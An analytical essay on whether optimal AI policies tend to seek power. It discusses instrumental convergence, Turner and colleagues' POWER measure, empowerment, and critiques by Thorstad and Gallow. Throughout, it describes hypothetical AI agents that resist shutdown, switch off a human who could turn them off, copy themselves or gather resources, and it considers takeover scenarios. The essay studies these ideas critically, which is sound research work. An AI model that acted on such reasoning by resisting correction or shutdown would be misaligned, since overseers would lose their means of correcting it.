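# Do optimal policies seek power? Optimal power, suboptimal power and the opportunities an agent can actually exploit

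## The claim that most goals make power useful

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, which are the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have relied on this claim since the late 2000s because it would let them predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing what the machine is for. Most of the means usually listed, such as staying in operation, money, information and open options, are forms of power in the everyday sense of the ability to achieve a range of goals, so people often shorten the claim to say that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. From 2019 onwards Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, worked with several colleagues to turn this shorter claim into theorems about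 ideal decision-makers. Researchers still disagree about how much the theorems imply about decision-makers that fall short of the ideal.

A technician is about to switch off a laboratory robot, which can either stay where it is or roll into the corridor, beyond the technician's reach. An observer who does not know the robot's goal has to guess which it will do. The robot must be running to make coffee or shelve books. Being switched off would better serve a few goals, such as using as little electricity as possible, but these seem to be a minority, so the observer would probably guess that the robot will move to the corridor. This guess relies on a count of goals, and it also assumes that the robot can work out which option serves its goal and will act accordingly.

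### Where the thesis comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first widely read form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The systems would improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. His recurring example is a robot built only to play chess. The robot can play no more games once someone turns it off, so nearly anything that prevents this is worth doing by its own measure of success. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, he predicts that such a robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He adds that the argument does not depend on the particular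 goal or the architecture.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a single conditional. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. He answers the charge of anthropomorphism by applying the same reasoning to committees, companies and bacteria. He concedes that it does not apply to "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but sets these aside as irrelevant to most real systems. The conditional is hard to fault for any goal that meets its premise, but a claim about most goals also requires some way of counting them, which Omohundro did not offer.

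Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, preserving one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for such values, observing that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but nobody would say people have a drive to do it.

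Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes it, Bostrom advises humility about what a superintelligence's ends would be, but not about the means it would use.

Bostrom also hedged more than people who cite him usually do. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals have already taken what was available. He thought the strategic complications that arise among several powerful agents were poorly understood. Even where the convergent reasons apply and the agent recognises them, its specific actions may be hard to predict.

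Bostrom's definition combines a claim about goals and environments, that survival would help with most goals, with a claim about agents, that they will pursue survival. The second claim follows from the first only if agents notice that survival helps and can make use of it. Bostrom connects the two through intelligence. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons, which is why he mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence. The inference is weaker for less intelligent agents.

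Neither writer relied much on an explicit concept of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how later authors grouped the separate items under that concept, because a surviving agent has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources and information add to it. Turner explained the intuition on the podcast AXRP by saying that the ability to do one thing often goes together with the ability to do another, since death removes both and a gain in speed probably helps both. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts when nothing is known about the agent's goals. He also cites two recent sceptics. Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power-seeking among them, and David Thorstad argues that the formal results do not show what they are claimed to show.

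### The exchange of 2019

An older objection is that the claim projects human psychology onto machines. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), a short article for Scientific American. They argued that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, so it never acquired a survival instinct or the impulse to dominate that grows out of one. Prominent researchers then argued about this publicly on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of that exchange.

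Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the charge of anthropomorphism with a toy model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution is to press the button, although nobody has built in hatred or a wish for power. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it succeeds as a reply because the behaviour comes from the reward and the layout of the model, not from any instinct. But the result holds for every probability, however small, only if pressing the button doesn't itself reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it delays the coffee and the robot discounts later coffee, a small enough risk is not worth removing.

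Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. Outside the toy model, he argued, attacking people invites retaliation, and an omnipotent robot would have countless gentler ways to guard its off switch. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely. Russell replied that he had spoken only of the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is itself one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador's objection still holds as a claim about environments, because which action is optimal depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives, and such a simple model omits most of them.

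LeCun's replies were mostly about which objectives people would choose to build. He said engineers would include safeguard terms in the objective and keep a way to change it when something went wrong. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true for a goal with a definite end, but the end can be harder to reach than it looks. Bostrom had already imagined an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which keeps checking its count and gathering resources for the checks because no other action has higher expected value.

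LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. In his account, engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out the task without regard to that objective. His claim about autonomy is now dated. Tarsney, writing six years later, describes "language agents" that plan towards an objective stated in ordinary language, carry out the plan and revise it as feedback arrives. LeCun's point about training still raises a fair question about whether training on an objective produces a system that pursues it.

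Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the disagreement was ultimately about whether people can handle misalignment between the values of machines and those of their makers. By then the discussion had moved away from instrumental convergence. Nobody had held the environment fixed, varied the goals, and asked how often seeking power is the best choice.

### States, policies and rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study this claim using Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each action, and a reward for each state. Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transition function fixed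 and let the reward function, which represents the goal, vary.

The laboratory robot can be modelled with five states. From the *start* it can go to *off* or to the *corridor*, and from the corridor it can go to the *kitchen* or the *library*. Off, kitchen and library are final states, which the robot never leaves. Every transition is certain.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The agent has a real choice only at the start and in the corridor, so there are four policies. Two of them switch the agent off at the start and differ only in what it would do in the corridor, which it never enters. That leaves three distinct courses: switch off, go to the kitchen, or go to the library.

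To compare courses one needs a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π from a state *s* is the expected sum

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the present state and the later states are those that π leads to. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen course gives a weight of 1 to the start, 0.9 to the corridor and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to the kitchen. Switching off gives 1 to the start and 9 to off. The weights add up to 10 in both cases, which is 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can only spread a fixed total over different states. The reward function decides how much each share is worth.

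The table gives the value of each course from the start, with no reward at the start or in the corridor. The off state can carry a reward like any other, since a goal may not depend on whether the robot is running.

| Rewards | γ | Switch off | Kitchen | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1, others 0 | 0.9 | 0 | **8.1** | 0 |
| Off 1, others 0 | 0.9 | **9** | 0 | 0 |
| Off 0.6, kitchen 1, library 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | **8.1** | 2.43 |
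| Off 0.6, kitchen 1, library 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.15 |

An optimal policy earns at least as much expected discounted reward as any other, and the bold figures mark its value in each row. The last two rows have the same rewards but different optimal choices. The rooms are one step further away than off, so a robot that discounts heavily chooses off even when a room has a larger reward. With these transitions and non-negative rewards, staying on is strictly better exactly when γ times the larger of the two room rewards exceeds the reward for off.

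If a single unit of reward is placed in each of the three final states in turn, staying on is optimal in two of the three cases, because two of the states lie beyond the corridor. The count doesn't depend on the agent fearing death or wanting control. The theorems of Turner and colleagues extend this kind of count to much larger environments that have suitable symmetries.

### What optimality takes for granted

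The optimal value of a state is the maximum over all policies, where a policy is any assignment of an action to every state, whether or not an agent has a way to find it. Suppose the kitchen door has a keypad with 10,000 possible codes, and a single wrong entry sends the robot to the library permanently. One policy enters the right code on the first attempt, so the optimal value for a coffee-loving robot is still 8.1. A robot that does not know the code and guesses at random can expect 8.1/10,000, or 0.00081. If being off carried a reward of only 0.01, switching off would be worth 0.09 to this robot, over a hundred times more than guessing, but the optimal policy would still be to go to the kitchen.

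This kind of optimality takes the transition probabilities as given and ignores the computation needed to find a policy. A policy in an MDP also responds to the true state of the world, but in most real tasks an agent observes only part of that state. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and they acknowledge that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

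Much of the 2019 disagreement came from treating separate questions as one. One of these, whether optimal policies tend to seek power, can be settled by proof once someone has defined power and "most goals". Russell's coffee robot example concerns this question, as do the theorems showing that under certain symmetries most reward functions favour keeping options open.

Whether real agents seek power depends on things the proofs leave out. Designers do not choose goals at random, and training may produce a system that pursues no stable goal or pursues one badly. LeCun's remark about systems that execute a task without regard to the objective concerns this question, which a theorem about optimal policies cannot settle.

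Turner and colleagues' main measure of power, POWER, is the best value attainable from a state, averaged over reward functions. It ignores limits on the agent's computation, so it counts the kitchen as available to the robot in the corridor whether or not the robot has the code. Their appendix defines a variant, suboptimal POWER, which uses the policies the agent would actually follow. Without the code, the robot can reach only one final state on purpose from the corridor, the library, and the off switch also leads to one. Staying on therefore loses almost all of its advantage, which came from having two rooms to choose between.

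## Power as the average of what could be achieved

To prove anything about power-seeking, one needs a number for how much power an agent has in a given state. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of their paper, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. Philosophers call this the dispositional view, since it treats power as a capacity an agent has even if it never uses it. Turner told AXRP that French usage supports this view, because *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the theory, he writes that the view also explains why some things count as resources. Money serves many goals in a modern city, but it would be of very little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

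### From ability to a formula

To capture goals in general, Turner and colleagues draw the reward function R at random from some distribution and take the expectation of the optimal value V*(s), which they call the average optimal value. The agent finds the best policy for each reward function before the observer averages the results. This order matters because if one policy had to serve every reward function, and each state's reward were uniform between 0 and 1, every policy would average 1/2 per step and extra options would have no value.

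Economists had used the same kind of average forty years earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose an "opportunity set" now and a single object from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant before knowing what she will want to eat. Someone who prefers flexibility ranks every set at least as high as each of its subsets. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes out the value that Kreps's theorem assigns to a menu A, which in slightly different notation is

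V(A) = Σ μ(t) · max u(x, t)

The sum runs over possible future tastes t, μ(t) is the probability of each taste, and the maximum is the value of the best item x in the menu under that taste. If we replace menus with states, items with policies and tastes with reward functions, the sum becomes the average optimal value. But Kreps's diner is uncertain about her future tastes, so she has a reason to want the longer menu. In Turner and colleagues' model, only the observer is uncertain. The robot knows its reward function from the start, so it has no use for an option that the function doesn't favour.

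Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which no action can change. Suppose the only reward function under consideration gives 1 to the corridor and 0 to everything else. The corridor then has an average optimal value of 1 and the off state has 0, although the robot can earn nothing further from either. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the total weight on rewards does. Turner and colleagues correct both defects in their definition:

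POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the present reward. The weights on later rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the weighted sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, with later steps counting for less. It lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do, and it converges as γ approaches 1. The table shows both measures for two of the laboratory robot's states, with rewards independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

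| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |

The robot is just as helpless in the off state at either discount rate, and POWER is the same at both.

### One option, two options and a case in between

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states, again using uniform rewards. The first is terminal, like the off state, so it has only one possible future. The agent receives the same randomly drawn reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average.

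The second state belongs to a pair. The agent can stay in either state or move between them, so it goes to the one with the higher reward and stays there, collecting the larger of two draws at every step. The larger draw is below x only if both draws are, which has probability x². It therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − x², and the area under this curve between 0 and 1 is the expected value, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The same calculation for n draws gives n/(n + 1). The expected value is 3/4 with three options and about 0.99 with a hundred, so the second option adds 1/6 to POWER while the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

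In the third state the agent can also stay or visit a neighbour, but the neighbour always sends it straight back. Call the state's own reward x and the neighbour's y. Staying forever averages x. Going back and forth averages (y + γx)/(1 + γ), which is better exactly when y is greater than x. Under the best policy, then, the agent gets the larger of the two rewards on the first step, the third and so on, and x on the steps between. The expected result is

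(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

The value is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, since an agent concerned only with the next step has the same choice here as in the second state. As γ approaches 1, the value falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, because the agent must return before it can collect the neighbour's reward again. The measure reflects both how many options an agent has and how freely it can use them over time.

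The early version of the paper proves some general facts about POWER in deterministic environments. POWER is lowest where the agent has only one possible future, and there it equals the mean reward. It is highest where the agent can reach every state in one step and remain there. Having to wait before making a choice lowers POWER. If the robot had to pass through three extra states, with no choice in any of them, before reaching the corridor, its POWER in the first of them would be 0.62 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.67 in the corridor.

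### Power-seeking as a comparison between actions

At a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to higher expected POWER at the next state. From the start, the robot can move to the corridor, where its POWER will be 2/3, or to the off state, where it will be 1/2. Moving to the corridor therefore seeks more POWER than switching off, whatever the robot's motive.

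Defining an action as power-seeking when it increases the agent's power would not work for the farsighted agents the theory is about. When γ is close to 1, the robot's POWER at the start is close to 3/4, because it can still reach all three final states, and both available actions lower that figure. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment and in the limit as γ approaches 1, a state always has at least as much POWER as any state reachable from it. By this measure, a farsighted agent that knows how to earn a fortune can already do whatever the fortune would let it do, so earning the money doesn't raise its POWER, though failing to earn it can lower its POWER.

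In an essay, Turner asks whether a clown gains power if he steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money, and answers that the question is badly posed. Stealing the money was POWER-seeking compared with leaving it alone, and burning it then threw that POWER away.

The comparison can also change with the discount rate γ. Suppose one door leads to a hallway with two rooms, and another leads to a hallway where the robot must wait one step before choosing among three rooms. With uniform rewards, the first hallway has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4. The second is higher only when γ exceeds 2/3, so whether choosing its door counts as power-seeking depends on how much weight the robot gives to later rewards.

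Power-seeking is not optimal by definition. On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. They could spend an extra step upgrading the device to reach that place too, which would add a little power but waste time for nearly every destination. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where the same thing happens. As γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER averages how much reward an agent could get, so a large gain for a few reward functions can raise it, whereas an action's probability of being optimal depends only on how many reward functions favour it. An agent that sought the most POWER at every step might never choose a final state.

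### Where the distribution enters

A state's POWER is defined only relative to a distribution over reward functions. Suppose the distribution contains a single reward function, which gives 1 to the off state and 0 to every other state. The off state then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible value, because the robot collects the full reward at every later step. The start also has a POWER of 1, because it is one step away from off. The corridor has a POWER of 0, so switching off is now the power-seeking action.

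On the dispositional view, a switched-off robot can have power if the only goal that counts is being off, though this sounds absurd if one assumes that such a robot must be powerless. In the early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues concede that a sufficiently tailored distribution over rewards could favour any part of an environment, and they avoid the problem by giving every state's reward the same distribution. In the 2021 version, they drop this assumption. They also consider the distributions produced by permuting which state gets which reward, and examine what holds for most of them.

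### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed another measure of control, empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next n actions and the state n steps later, or the most bits an observer could learn about the actions from that state, over all the ways the agent could choose them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps. The robot's two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at the start, 1 bit in the corridor and 0 bits when off. POWER with uniform rewards and γ near 1 ranks the three states in the same order.

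Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that the two measures disagree in other cases, and that empowerment then gives the wrong answer. They first object that someone has to choose the horizon n, and the result may depend on it. For example, suppose a robot must return to a central hub after every visit to one of two rooms. Starting from the hub, it has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd and none when n is even, so its empowerment doesn't converge as n grows. With uniform rewards, its POWER does converge, to 7/12, as γ approaches 1.

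The other complaint is that empowerment can miss differences in the paths available to an agent. Suppose a robot passes through one of two middle rooms and ends in one of two final rooms. In the first building, each middle room leads to a different final room. In the second, each leads to both. The robot's empowerment is the same in both buildings because it can reach two states after one step and two after two steps. But the robot can choose the better middle room and the better final room independently only in the second building. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 2/3 in the second building and about 0.62 in the first.

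Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be repaired for such cases, perhaps by measuring information about whole trajectories, and later papers make similar repairs. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the full trajectory and lets actions respond to what has happened so far. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time set by the discount rate. The appendix's examples therefore count against the original definition more than against the general idea. Even with these repairs, the definition of empowerment does not refer to goals.

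Ji and colleagues draw an independent, normally distributed reward for each state and ask how well an agent does on average if it can pick the best of its learned skills after seeing the rewards. This average is similar in form to POWER, but the agent can choose only from the skills in the set. They prove that, with finitely many states, the average is at least about half the mutual information between the skills and the future states, measured in nats. So high empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue unknown goals.

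Empowerment does not guarantee the right ranking of states by average best reward. In one counterexample, an agent at one state can reliably reach either of two final states, while an agent at another state can aim for any of three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher at the first state, because its outcomes are easier to tell apart, but the average best reward is higher at the second. The guarantee itself fails when the reward distribution favours some states over others, and also in continuous spaces with smoothly varying rewards, where an agent may have many distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place and so earn nearly the same reward.

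Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which takes a list of goals and combines the probabilities that a person would attain each one if they pursued it. An assistant told to maximise a person's empowerment may choose an interface with endless settings that none of these goals requires over one that lets the person attain every goal. Even after the researchers excluded such cases from their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures they studied agreed on the best state only about half the time.

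POWER ignores trivial differences between states only if its reward distribution reflects which differences matter. Suppose a modeller splits the library into a hundred states that differ only in which lamp is lit, and the robot can switch freely among them. Empowerment rises from 0 to 6.6 bits, and POWER with independent uniform rewards rises from 1/2 to 100/101. POWER would stay at 1/2 if every reward function in the distribution gave the hundred states the same reward. Empowerment can't be corrected this way because its definition doesn't include information about which differences matter.

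## Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

The theorems about optimal policies compare a reward function with its permutations, the versions that give the same rewards to different states. In environments with the right symmetries, where the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, at least as many permutations favour keeping options open as oppose it. Getting from this to a forecast about a machine takes an argument with roughly three steps:

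1. Most permutations of any reward function make it optimal to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown.
2. The goal of a future agent is in some sense a draw from those permutations.
3. So the agent will probably seek power.

Turner and colleagues prove a version of the first step. The second step is a claim about where goals come from, which facts about the environment can't establish. They point out that their results hold even when an observer knows which reward function the agent will optimise. Suppose everyone knows that the laboratory robot gets a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for anything else. Two of the three ways of placing that reward in a final state still favour the corridor, but the robot will switch itself off. The count gives a probability only if there is some reason to treat the permutations as about equally likely.

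### How likely each goal is

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this problem after a short talk that Turner gave under his online name, TurnTrout. Averaging over goals requires a measure, or a rule for how much each goal counts, and Habryka suspected that power appears only under a very specific measure. Someone who sampled only strange goals that reward being unable to do things would find agents that care only about switching themselves off.

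Turner replied that a system with finitely many states has natural neutral distributions over reward functions. One is the maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in as little information as possible. Another draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He thought that one then needs little further information about which goals are reasonable. He acknowledged that it is unclear what the maximum-entropy distribution would be over an infinite space of utility functions, and said that his theorems covered only finite MDPs.

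The theorems in the 2021 version of the paper give a better answer, because they cover the permutations of any distribution, including Habryka's. But "most" still depends on a measure, one that counts every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely to be specified than others. In their discussion, they add that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. They also note that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

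The robot example shows how much such information can matter. Suppose its single unit of reward is *w* times as likely to be on the off state as on either room. The robot then stays on with probability 2/(2 + *w*), which is 67% when *w* is 1, 50% when *w* is 2, and 10% when *w* is 18. With a thousand rooms, *w* would have to be 9,000 to bring the probability down to 10%. The count therefore determines how strongly the process that produces goals must favour the safe ones to achieve a given probability of shutdown, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular process does so. Turner and colleagues suggest that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify, which is plausible, but they do not derive it from their theorems.

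### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026) gives a more detailed criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he asks what the theorems would have to show to support fears of a catastrophe. He distinguishes three increasingly strong claims, the first two of which are the halves of Bostrom's definition. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that the agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

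Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Thorstad focuses on the argument's later steps. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Becoming a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail.

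Neither example weakens the theorems much, because an MDP's reward function represents everything the agent cares about. If an agent has scruples about robbery, the reward function can include a penalty for every state in which the agent has robbed someone, and an optimal policy already weighs that penalty against the money. For ideal agents, then, a result about which actions are optimal is also a result about what they pursue.

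The step to catastrophic pursuit is harder to defend. Most reward functions favour the corridor over being off, but we can't infer from this how much the robot would give up to get there, or what it would do to a technician in its way. Tarsney argues that the precise probabilities matter less than one might think, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair point about the word "likely", but those tendencies could still be mild.

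Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*. Their clearest result concerns shutdown, and he thinks resistance to shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument. The result could rebut the objection that people could turn off a machine that was trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that farsighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for the conjecture and rejects both. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will need all the resources it can get. He replies that eliminating people might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agent's search for POWER is itself the danger. He replies that having POWER only means being well placed to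 achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to drink green tea or save the whales.

This understates the shutdown result in one respect, because Thorstad states it as a claim about agents whose goals would disempower humanity, whereas the theorem covers reward functions in general. If an agent with a slightly wrong goal resists shutdown, its designers lose their simplest way of correcting the mistake, even if the goal looked harmless at first. That is a serious problem, though much less serious than the takeover in Thorstad's third claim. He seems to be right about the conjecture on resources. Turner and colleagues themselves write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney gives a case where it would not, in which friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked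 for. Each has complete power over the order without having taken any from the others.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses another example to show that the same counting argument can favour harmless behaviour. In the original environment, the agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown state that it can never leave. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland, where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem that favoured the rooms over shutdown now favours Dreamland over the rooms.

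Suppose Dreamland, which has 98 states, replaces the laboratory robot's off state. A single unit of reward can now go in the kitchen, the library or any of Dreamland's states, so 98 of the 100 possible placements send the robot to Dreamland. With an ordinary off switch, only one of the three possible placements sent it to the off state.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to remove the threat. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them all alike, they can no longer argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but he thinks it abandons the kind of argument that produced the original result.

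The problem with Dreamland as a safety measure is that it is guaranteed to last only in the model. A real version would run on computers that people could unplug, so an agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to stop people from unplugging them. Dreamland would be an easy fix only if the agent could not affect the world outside it, or had no reason to.

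The second answer can still use counting if we first merge the states that no plausible goal would tell apart and then permute what is left. Dreamland would become a single outcome, while the kitchen and the library would remain separate because making coffee and shelving books are different goals. Two placements in three would again favour staying on. However, merging states requires some knowledge of which differences are likely to matter to the agent's goals, just as ignoring the lamps in the library did, so the argument no longer works for an agent about whose goals we know nothing.

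### Goals that somebody has selected

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2. It will choose shutdown, even though it would choose one of the rooms if the 3 were swapped with the value of a state in that room. He thinks the most natural way to make the permutations relevant is to say that the agent is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other sets of values.

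To show why he doubts this, Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could either help across the street or rob. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. The permutation swaps these values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different genes and parents. He then adds blackmail and murder as options, valued at −150 and −500. The share of permutations that favour a crime rises from one half to three quarters (18 of 24), but he becomes no more likely to commit one.

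Whether a longer list of crimes or harmful goals matters depends on how upbringing or training rules them out. Suppose each harmful goal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving training, and no two can survive together. The total risk is then 0.03% with three harmful goals and 10% with a thousand. But if training instills something general, such as concern for other people, it rules out all the harmful goals at once, and a longer list doesn't raise the risk. Thorstad's example is convincing because human decency mostly works in this second way. How far machine training does too is an empirical question.

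The example also has a wide margin, since he would have to be wrong by 101 units before robbery looked better than helping. The margin for shutdown may be much smaller. Suppose the robot's discount rate is 0.99 and its designers intend a reward of 0.9 for being off and 0.85 for the kitchen. The robot should switch off, because 0.99 × 0.85 is about 0.84. If training produces a reward of 0.95 for the kitchen instead, the robot will stay on. That takes only a small error in the goal, not a wild permutation of it. Thorstad could reply that a small error is unlikely to make an agent accept grievous harm to humanity in order to stay on, and the theorems don't show otherwise.

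As evidence about real systems, he describes a brief exchange with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because the purpose was to save lives. The answer suggests that designers no longer have to write goals as crude formulas that a machine will take literally. But it is weak evidence about conduct, because his question raised the moral issue, which a system carrying out a long task has to notice for itself.

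*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, put more weight on such understanding. Thorstad complained there that these arguments treat machines as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons against doing so. One reply, based on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could understand those reasons perfectly and not care about them. Thorstad accepts that one could argue this, but insists that someone has to make the argument. The theorems can't settle the matter, because they take the reward function as given and don't model how the agent came to have it.

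### What random desires favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would then do. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to every way the world might turn out. He counts the desires as random if an observer expects each world to satisfy her equally well, thinks a value above that average is as likely as one equally far below it, and learns nothing about one world's value from the value of another.

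Under these assumptions he proves that, in any one-off choice, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This is because the difference between the expected utilities of two acts is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. If Sia has only two options, and one of them gives her resources or keeps her alive, she has a 50% chance of taking it.

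A bias appears once there are three or more options. Gallow now also assumes that the values of all the worlds follow the same bell curve. The value of an act with uncertain consequences is an average of several of these values, and averages tend to fall nearer the middle, so such an act is less often the best or the worst option. Suppose two acts each have one certain outcome, while a third is a fair coin toss between two further outcomes. Each certain act is best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. Sia therefore leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also shows that with *n* options, the probability that Sia chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 25% with three options but under 0.1% with eleven, so the result guarantees only that random desires never rule an option out.

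This bias doesn't obviously favour the usual list of convergent goals. Sia may not know what she would choose after improving her own mind, so cognitive enhancement could leave more to chance. Her survival could also leave more to chance if her presence is disruptive.

Sequences of choices produce a second bias, which is the one closest to the theorems. Suppose each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes of independent and identically distributed value, the first is the best only one time in five, so she waits on the first day with probability 80%. The robot's corridor is similarly attractive because it leads to a choice between two rooms. If a coin toss decided which room the robot entered, Gallow's first result would apply and the robot would be as likely to switch off as to enter the corridor.

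A bias towards having more choices can favour risking death over staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play than to take the safe option, since playing can lead to further choices. The effect is much stronger if she commits to a whole plan at the start than if she decides afresh at every stage.

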